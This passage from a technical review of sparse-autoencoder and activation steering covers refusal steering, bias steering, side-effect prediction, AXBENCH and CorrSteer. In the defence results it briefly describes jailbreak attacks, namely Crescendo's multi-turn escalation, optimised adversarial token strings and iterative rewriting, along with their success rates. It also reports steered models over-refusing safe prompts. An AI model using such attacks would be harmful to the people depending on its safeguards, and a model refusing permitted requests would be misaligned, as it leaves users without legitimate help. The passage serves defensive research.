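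Repeating the edit at every token can also make the model repeat words. Many features are normally active on a single word or short phrase, but clamping keeps them active throughout the text. A feature that promotes a particular word then promotes it at every step, and each repetition becomes part of the input for the next token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes repeated tokens as a common failure when researchers steer strongly with ordinary SAEs. Its method trains some features to stay active over whole sequences, and these worked over a wider range of steering strengths.

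### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 and tested it on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, including jailbreaks. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

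| Test | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The edit also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher setting. A system prompt about safety reduced the rate to 29.4% and hardly affected the benchmarks, but the prompt was much less effective on Wild Guard.

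A refusal feature would be expected to make the model refuse some safe requests, but the benchmark losses are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other letter. Its score on high school world history fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on elementary mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, fell from 51% to 37%.

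The SAE's reconstruction error did not cause the losses. O'Brien and colleagues added the error back when they steered, and even without that correction, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when they left the features unchanged. Turning up a philosophy feature from the same refusal could reduce accuracy even more, so the losses were not specific to safety. With this feature turned up, the model answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription by discussing Kant, and named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

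Another refusal feature, 20528, shows that an edit's direction matters as well as its size. Its decoder vector has the same length as that of feature 22373, but clamping feature 20528 to 12 lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 76.9%. It also raised refusals less, to 79.1% on unsafe prompts and 19.5% on safe ones.

Steering can suddenly damage a model's other abilities as its strength increases. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one refusal feature to 2 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 76.5% and lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 2 points, to 76.6%. Clamping it to 3 raised refusals to 82.2% but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 7.1%.

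### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after Golden Gate Claude, tested whether steering would work in measured tests as well as in striking examples. Durmus and colleagues varied the strength of each of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, from −20 to 20.

For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical questions stayed fairly steady at steering strengths between −5 and 5, which the team called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. The study's appendix, Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, shows how the text changed as the team turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and with "she". At 5, the model used "she" and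 added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about men in elementary teaching.

Steering some features had unexpected effects even within the tolerable range. Moving the gender feature from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10%, but also raised age bias by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. Steering a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

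The SAE may not be causing these shifts, since prompts had similar effects, according to the appendix. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. The model seems to connect the two topics, perhaps because people's opinions on them are often correlated. If so, a dictionary with cleaner features would not necessarily remove this side effect.

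Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ. Such results call for some caution because in a later paper, *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built ordinary steering vectors from BBQ examples and improved BBQ scores by 12.8% on average, but scores on StereoSet, another bias test, by only 1%.

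### What later studies found

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also found a tolerable range of −5 to 5, using open models and SAEs, though accuracy was highest with no steering. But it multiplies a feature's current value, while Anthropic added a fixed amount, so the two ranges don't describe edits of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the range varies by feature. Clamping one refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B to 3 left TruthfulQA accuracy at 60%, while clamping another to 3 reduced it to 24%.

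Automatic tools can easily push a model past its tolerable range. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which takes a request such as "be funny" and chooses the SAE features and strengths itself. Across 14 such requests, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell from 64% to 46%, and the coherence of its written reasoning fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5. The larger Llama 3.3 70B declined less, with accuracy falling from 86% to 73% and coherence from 4.9 to 3.9. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted answers without the required tag as wrong. The styles themselves were not the problem, since asking for them in a prompt did not lower average accuracy.

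Ong and colleagues have measured unintended changes in related behaviours most thoroughly. They steered three models using difference-in-means vectors for about 50 behaviours and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007.

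Steering tended to make the model either more expansive, with longer explanations and more initiative, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of this variation. The effects were often lopsided. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity cannot predict both effects, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. It explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. A developer therefore can't establish that an edit is safe by checking that its direction overlaps little with the refusal direction.

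In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 control methods, including two based on SAEs, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. When they switched the prompts from English to four other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

### Predicting side effects from the feature

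Developers usually learn about side effects by steering with a feature and checking the results. Duan tested whether a few measurements that take little compute could be used to predict a feature's side effects, using 300 SAE features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs for the first two use a plain ReLU, Gemma's uses JumpReLU, and Llama's keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

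Duan added each feature's decoder direction once, at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the list of changes for passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average over all $n$ passages, the feature's stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

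A feature that always has the same effect scores 1. If it has one effect on half the passages and an equally large, perpendicular effect on the rest, it scores 0.71. For the second measure, collateral spread, Duan counted how many features in a later layer's SAE changed by more than 0.05, then divided the count by the size of the change in token scores.

The predictors came from four groups of measurements, all made without steering:

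- the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, and how crowded the decoder direction's surroundings are
- how often and how strongly the feature is active on ordinary text
- which other features tend to be active at the same time
- how much the decoder direction would change token scores if the model skipped its later layers

Duan used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to combine the predictors, and tested the predictions on features left out of the fitting. The main version did not use activation strength. The rank correlation between predicted and actual collateral counts was 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.61 for Pythia, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.63 for Llama. In every model, the combined predictors did better on average than the feature's frequency or activation strength alone. For Gemma, however, they lost most of their ability to predict stability after Duan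 accounted for the size of the edit's effect and the feature's usual activation.

In a more practical test, Duan used the regression to pick some features predicted to be clean and others predicted to be messy, then steered with both groups on new passages. A clean feature should have higher stability and lower collateral spread than a messy one.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | Reliable difference |
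|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.43 and 0.45 | Collateral spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.21 and 0.28 | Collateral spread |

The result for collateral spread in GPT-2 was no longer statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama, the supposedly clean features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect, but their own effects still varied greatly from passage to passage.

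The most useful single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which correlated at 0.47 with the number of later features disturbed. Khan and colleagues had found that crowded features often need less force to steer, so the features that are easiest to steer may also be among those that disturb the most later features, at least in GPT-2. In Pythia and Llama, the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral spread. In Gemma, the best predictor was the length of the encoder vector, which predicted stability.

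Duan attributes these differences partly to the dictionaries. The GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs have the most crowded decoder directions, so crowding is more informative there. Gemma's directions are much less crowded, but many more of its features are active together. Llama's decoder vectors vary in length, so adding each one once makes a larger edit for some features than for others. The four settings differ in both model and SAE type, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

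Another test on Llama changed only the SAE's dictionary, from about 32,000 features to 128,000. The regression still worked, but screening now helped with stability instead of collateral spread. It helped only when it used the direct effect on token scores. A developer can therefore reuse Duan's procedure on a new SAE but must refit the predictors, which requires steering with a sample of the new SAE's features.

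Duan's measures also do not cover side effects that users would notice, such as repetition or lost reasoning ability, because the experiment edited one token and generated no text. Some collateral change may be desirable, since turning up a feature for London should activate later features for England.

Ong and colleagues predict changes in behaviour more directly. They use unsteered text to estimate how steering will change a later layer, then use linear probes to predict which behaviours that change will affect. For the large side effects they flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases.

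### Remedies and what they cost

Lowering the steering strength is the simplest way to reduce side effects, and it can work well when weak steering is enough for the task. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 and tested the steered model against an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But they had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so strings optimised against the steered one might succeed more often. Against another attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, clamping feature 22373 to 4 reduced the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. Reducing it to 10% required a clamp of 12, the setting that lowered the benchmark scores so much.

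Conditional steering applies the edit only when it seems necessary. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether each prompt was unsafe, and clamped feature 22373 to 12 only if it was. The model then refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. This removed most of the side effects, but it requires running a second model, and the edit isn't applied to unsafe prompts that the classifier misses, including jailbreaks that fool it. A developer with a good classifier could also block the flagged requests, so steering is more useful for borderline prompts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

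The model's own activations can instead determine when to steer, but the threshold may be wrong. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steers only where an activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting harmless text and the model's MMLU score dropped by 16 points. The same method did little harm when it steered towards compassion. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the refusal feature's existing value, hoping that this would leave unrelated prompts unaffected. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, because the encoder computed small nonzero values for the feature even on MMLU questions.

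Developers can also correct the edit itself, as SAE-targeted steering does by subtracting effects common to many directions. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the activation's length fixed and uses data on how activations normally vary to look for the least disruptive edit that moves it far enough towards the target. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steers the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens and limits the disturbance with a projection. This method kept more than 95% of the steering effect while holding the loss on other tasks below 10%.

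A correction protects only what the developer's data represents, and it can remove some of the intended effect. If a steering vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a protected direction, removing the overlap leaves a vector of length 0.8. The result also no longer points along the feature's decoder direction, so the feature's label is a less reliable guide to what the edit will do. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model on ordinary activations and uses it to move steered ones back into their usual range. This improved SAE steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it requires training and running an extra model, whose corrections are harder to inspect than a single vector.

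To reduce repetition, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers at randomly selected tokens and adds a setting meant to preserve the rest of the activation. With that setting on, the text repeated fewer phrases and another model assigned it a much higher probability.

Pruning means dropping features from an edit that uses several. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 12, the model refused 98.8% of unsafe prompts but also 90.3% of safe ones, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 8.3%. Dropping feature 20528 raised GSM8K accuracy to 35.6% and lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by only 2.8 points. Pruning requires a developer to test the features separately and in combination.

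### How to test an edit

A test should start with a range of strengths, including zero, and use one set of questions to choose a strength and another to check it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this with differences in means for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested it on new questions.

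With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only 9 still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit are probably due to too little data. If an edit changes 6% of answers, half for better and half for worse, then testing it on 1,500 questions leaves an uncertainty of about 1.2 points either way. Overall accuracy would not change in that case, so Cho and colleagues count the answers that went from right to wrong.

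The inputs should include harmless requests that resemble the target, such as the question about killing a Python process, to show whether the intended change spreads too far. They should also include tasks that were not used to choose the strength. Raj's edits at the 3-point limit lowered GSM8K accuracy by 10.2 points on average, even though they were chosen to protect three other benchmarks. With only 64 GSM8K questions, the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Scoring a broad list of behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did, can catch changes in related concepts that a developer would not think to check.

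Comparing the edit with random directions of the same length also helps explain its side effects. If the random directions do as much damage as the chosen one, the size of the edit is probably responsible, and lowering its strength or editing fewer tokens may help. If they do much less, the direction itself is causing the damage. Raj used 20 random directions for each edit and, in a stricter comparison, scaled random directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit did. The real edits still had a far larger effect on the intended behaviour.

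Finally, a steered model has to be able to write long answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steered text could lose coherence even when tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict it. When Raj let models write up to 4,096 tokens, 12 of 288 sets of answers included one that did not end within the limit, all from Llama 3.1 8B. Raj excluded those sets before scoring, but a developer deciding whether to use an edit should count such answers as failures.

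## Feature steering and fine-tuning tested side by side

A developer choosing between steering and fine-tuning also needs to know how well each one produces the intended change. Results from separate papers can't be compared directly, because the papers use different models, concepts and scoring. Wu and colleagues released AXBENCH in January 2025 to test both approaches on the same tasks. SAE steering performed far worse than fine-tuning and prompting. Later studies got better results from SAE features, but some also changed the task.

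### AXBENCH

AXBENCH measures how well a method makes a model work a given concept into its answers. Wu and colleagues used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and picked 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. They took the concepts from the labels that language models had written for SAE features, so every concept had a matching SAE feature, at least according to the labels.

The training data for each concept contained 144 answers to instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 that included the concept, and Gemma wrote the other 72 without being told to include anything. Fine-tuning used only the answers with the concept, while the difference-in-means method used both sets. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to refer to the concept even if it seemed out of context. SAE steering added the decoder direction of the feature whose label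 supplied the concept.

In the test, Gemma answered 10 instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($F$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for including the concept ($C$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}$$

A 0 on any of the three scores makes the overall score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, give examples. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, Gemma 2 9B with an alcohol feature turned up answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The answer got 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 2 for following the instruction, or 1.5 overall. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but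 0 for following the instruction, so it got 0 overall.

These are the average scores in AXBENCH:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested | – |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
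| SAE feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

The full fine-tuning score covers only the first 20 concepts, because training a whole model for each concept takes so much computation.

Every nonzero overall score is at least 1, so SAE steering's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its answers scored 0. The gap was also spread widely across concepts. When Wu and colleagues compared the methods one concept at a time, LoRA had an 82.5% win rate against SAE steering, with ties counting as half a win.

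### A trained vector closes most of the gap

LoReFT, a low-rank form of representation fine-tuning, scored higher than LoRA even though it edits only activations. These scores therefore do not show that changing weights works better than changing activations.

ReFT-r1 is the most useful comparison for SAE steering, because it also steers by adding one vector at one layer. Wu and colleagues introduced it with the benchmark. During training, it changes the activation at each token $i$ by

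$$h_i \to h_i + \bar a\,w$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the $k$ largest values of $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$ in the text. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ to make the wanted answers more probable, with a penalty on the readings outside the top $k$. The same vector therefore learns to detect the concept and to produce it. After training, the researchers steer with $\alpha w$, as they would with any other steering vector. Creating the 144 training texts for a concept cost them about 0.8 cents.

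ReFT-r1 adds a better vector in the same place as SAE steering and scores over three times as high, closing 84% of the gap between SAE steering and LoRA. Most of the SAE's shortfall in this test therefore comes from which vector it adds. But a trained vector can still score badly. Another method, which trained its vector only to make the wanted answers more probable, without the detection part, scored 0.026. Wu and colleagues trained that vector at one strength and tested it at others, which may explain some of its failure.

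They also tested whether the SAE would do better with a different choice of feature. For each concept, they chose the feature whose activity best separated training texts with the concept from those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.942 for a difference in means. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad and colleagues' finding that few features are good at both recognising a word and producing it would explain why steering didn't improve too.

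The labels also put the SAE at a disadvantage. The other methods learned each concept from texts written to fit the label, while the SAE had to steer with an existing feature, whether or not the label described it correctly. If a label is wrong, the feature can have a clear and consistent effect and still score 0. Wu and colleagues accept that weak labels explain at least part of the SAE's poor result.

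### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAE features steer much better with better labels. For labels, they used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users put on their posts. The posts came from 11 forums, including cooking, law and physics. For each feature and tag, they tested how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They counted a feature as predicting a post's tag if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and they picked the best cut-off between 5% and 95%.

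They scored the predictions with a modified version of the F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier finds the right cases without raising false alarms:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it wrongly flags. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. If 1% of posts have the tag, $c$ is about 10, so a wrongly flagged post counts about ten times as much as a missed one.

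Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 5 other posts, and a second catches 80 but wrongly flags 40. The ordinary F1 score, with $c = 1$, is 0.73 for both. The modified score is 0.57 for the first and 0.27 for the second, so it favours features that respond to little besides the topic, even if they miss many posts about it.

Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, though prompting still did better.

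The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, because the LoRA scores come from AXBENCH's original concepts and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original labels, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than a label such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". LoRA might well have improved on the tags for the same reason.

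It is also unclear why this selection method succeeded when choosing features by classification had not helped in AXBENCH. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so Jørgensen and Hansen, like AXBENCH, were relying mostly on correlation. Their method probably worked because they could discard concepts. AXBENCH fixed each concept in advance and used the best feature for it, however poor the match. Jørgensen and Hansen searched every combination of feature and tag and kept only the closest matches, which excluded any tag without a good feature.

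AXBENCH tested how well a method can steer towards a concept that someone has already chosen. Keeping only the 50 best pairs therefore doesn't test the same thing. A developer who wants a model to discuss vaccines can't use a feature that steers it towards baseball, however well that feature works. The researchers would have had to fix a list of tags first and count every tag without a usable feature as a failure. They did show that an SAE can contain many features that steer well, and that the original labels hid some of them. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original labels, so the improvement came from choosing better features as well as from relabelling them.

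The result may depend on the model or its SAEs. In an appendix, Jørgensen and Hansen report that they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public SAEs for that model.

### How the two papers chose the strength

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AXBENCH used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a separate strength for each pair. But Wu and colleagues, who built AXBENCH, state that they chose the strength separately for every method and every concept.

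The main difference between the two studies is how much data they used to choose the steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. With so few answers at each strength, chance could easily determine which one was chosen, and it might then do badly on the test. This would lower the scores of all the steering methods but not those of prompting or fine-tuning, which have no strength to set. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They split the instructions into four parts, chose the strength on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this with ten different splits.

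This more careful search probably isn't the main reason for their better scores. They also tested 100 random features under the original labels, and the results largely agreed with AXBENCH's. If the search had made the difference, those features should have improved too.

AXBENCH also edits the activation differently, adding the feature's direction where Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report that clamping scored only 0.088, compared with 0.165 for adding. That is surprising, because the two edits are identical on every token where the feature is inactive, which is most of them. Their formula for clamping leaves out the encoder's threshold, so the feature would have some value on almost every token, and the edit would subtract that value. If their code did the same, even a clamp to a very low value could change the activation a lot. This would also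 fit their observation that weak and strong clamps had similar effects. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the kind of clamping that Templeton and colleagues used.

### CorrSteer against fine-tuning

AXBENCH tests whether a model brings up a topic, but developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at a task. Cho and colleagues compared steering and fine-tuning for that purpose. Their method, CorrSteer, steers with the features whose activity correlates best with correct answers. The figures below are for the version that uses one feature per layer, or 25 in Gemma 2 2B. Of the other two versions, one uses a single feature from the whole model, and the other drops the features that don't raise the score.

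To measure the damage each method did, they defined the side-effect ratio:

$$\text{side-effect ratio} = \frac{N_-}{N_- + N_+}$$

$N_-$ is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and $N_+$ is the number that went from wrong to right. Neither number includes answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

| Test | No steering | CorrSteer | Fine-tuning | Ratio, CorrSteer | Ratio, fine-tuning |
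|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21% | 55.48% | 55.75% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.40% | 30.93% | 35.32% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 54.44% | 40.34% | 47.00% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

CorrSteer and fine-tuning reached nearly the same accuracy on MMLU, but fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers (2,724 versus 879). CorrSteer corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 right answers wrong, a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, a net gain of 508.

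Rearranging the definition shows what the ratio adds to these figures:

$$\text{side-effect ratio} = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N_+ + N_-}\right)$$

When two methods have the same net gain, the one that changes fewer answers has the lower ratio. The MMLU result therefore means fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers for the same net gain. That matters to a developer whose users already rely on the answers the model gets right. But the ratio doesn't measure damage to abilities outside the task the developer is trying to improve.

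CorrSteer did worse on the other two tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, steering gained half a point while fine-tuning gained almost five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both methods lowered the model's score, and steering lowered it more on average. This version of CorrSteer did not have a lower side-effect ratio than fine-tuning on GSM8K, although the other two versions did, and Cho and colleagues write that steering's ratio is lower on all tasks. The GSM8K results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Cho and colleagues suggest that each step of a long solution may need different steering, which a fixed vector can't provide.

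Much of the gain from steering on MMLU may come from answering in the right format. Gemma 2 2B sometimes writes something other than A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four letters raised its accuracy from 52.23% to 55.39%, while steering raised it to 56.32%. Fixing the format could account for about three quarters of the improvement.

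Cho and colleagues answer this objection by removing the 11 features whose labels mention things like punctuation, code or formatting. Steering with the other 14 kept 89% of the average gain. However, a feature labelled "chemistry" can still make the model more likely to answer with a letter, so removing features by their labels doesn't rule out an effect on format. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same version of CorrSteer raised MMLU accuracy only from 61.41% to 61.71%.

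The SAE seemed to help on some tasks. A steering vector made from raw differences between activations reached 55.13% on MMLU, close to CorrSteer's score, but on GSM8K it turned 722 right answers wrong and corrected no wrong ones. The method in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also builds its steering direction from a few SAE features. This direction is expected to be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a difference in means.

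CorrSteer also made Gemma refuse more harmful requests, raising its average refusal rate on HarmBench from 46.6% to 73.8%. Cho and colleagues say that the model still rarely refused safe requests, but their own test of different steering strengths contradicts this. At the normal strength, refusals of safe prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. A side-effect ratio calculated on HarmBench can't measure refusals of safe requests, because every request in HarmBench is harmful. Cho and colleagues did not fine-tune a model to refuse, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would have done better.

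### Output formats and arithmetic

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, compared SAE features with differences in means on tasks that a program can check. The tasks included answering in JSON, a common data format, and writing entirely in lowercase. Xie removed the instructions for these tasks from the prompts and tried to get the same result by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

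The difference in means came from the same prompts with and without the instruction. To find SAE features, Xie listed those most active at the end of the prompt with the instruction, removed those that were just as prominent without it, and steered with one remaining feature at a time.

For JSON, steering with the difference in means succeeded on 97.56% of prompts, and steering with the best SAE feature succeeded on 43.9%. Just adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt worked 67.07% of the time. For lowercase, the difference in means succeeded on 95.56% of prompts, the best feature on 92.22%, and the written instruction on 80%. The percentages suggest that the lowercase test used about 90 prompts, so the two steering methods probably differed by only three answers.

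The labels were a poor guide to how well a feature would work in both tasks. All three features that Xie tried for JSON had JSON-related labels, but two of them succeeded on only 25.61% and 0% of prompts. The two lowercase features worked well even though their labels had no obvious connection with lowercase.

On mathematical problems, Xie reports that SAE steering beat the difference in means. The aim was to make the base versions of Gemma 2 solve problems step by step without examples in the prompt. A constant push made the model repeat a word such as "Since", so Xie let the strength fade as the answer grew:

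$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens written so far. With $\alpha = 600$, $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and about 0.8 at the ninth. Almost all of the steering is applied to the opening words, and Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding token to the prompt. Kazei's refusal edit also mainly changed how the answer began. If an opening phrase is enough to start the model reasoning, a developer could write one into the prompt instead of steering. Xie did not test fine-tuning.

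### Removing knowledge

Suppressing a concept is a harder test of an SAE than adding one, because the edit has to change every feature that carries the concept. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to stop small Gemma models from answering questions about hazardous biology. Setting biology features to zero did not work, so they had to make the values negative. This may be because zeroing those features leaves in place whatever the reconstruction error and the other features contain. Editing a single feature could block answers to some questions with little damage outside biology. When the researchers edited several features to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method for unlearning.

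Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) got better results in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* by making the edit conditional. Their dynamic SAE guardrails use the features to detect whether a prompt concerns the forbidden topic, and intervene only if it does. They report that this method balances forgetting and general ability better than leading unlearning methods. Some of that advantage may come from choosing when to intervene, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues steered only on prompts that a classifier had flagged. The knowledge also stays in the weights, as with any activation edit.

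Cho and colleagues adapted the guardrails' rule for choosing features and got 52.81% on MMLU, barely above the unsteered model. But they were using the rule to raise accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the guardrails remove knowledge.

### Steering with neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that steering with a model's own neurons, which requires no SAE, works about as well as trained methods. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that most activate each one, automatically generated descriptions, and a readout of what its output vector contributes.

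The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search. A vector can therefore be competitive for steering without being the best detector. Wu and colleagues found the reverse when they chose SAE features by classification.

Looking at neurons' outputs seems to matter when choosing among them. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron has an automatic description based on when it activates, and that description doesn't mention John, so someone choosing from such descriptions alone would miss the neuron.

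These results don't show how neurons compare with fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap's examples of trained tools are SAEs, probes and steering vectors, and a neuron could match all of those and still perform much worse than LoRA fine-tuning.

### Larger models, better judges and harder tasks

The comparisons with fine-tuning in AXBENCH and CorrSteer used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the methods may rank differently in larger ones. In AXBENCH, prompting scored 0.715 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.074 on Gemma 2 9B, while SAE steering scored almost the same on both and LoRA scored slightly worse on the 9B model. If that pattern continued, prompting would become harder to beat as models grew, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. Wu and colleagues could not test a larger Gemma model because the concept list for its SAEs was not public.

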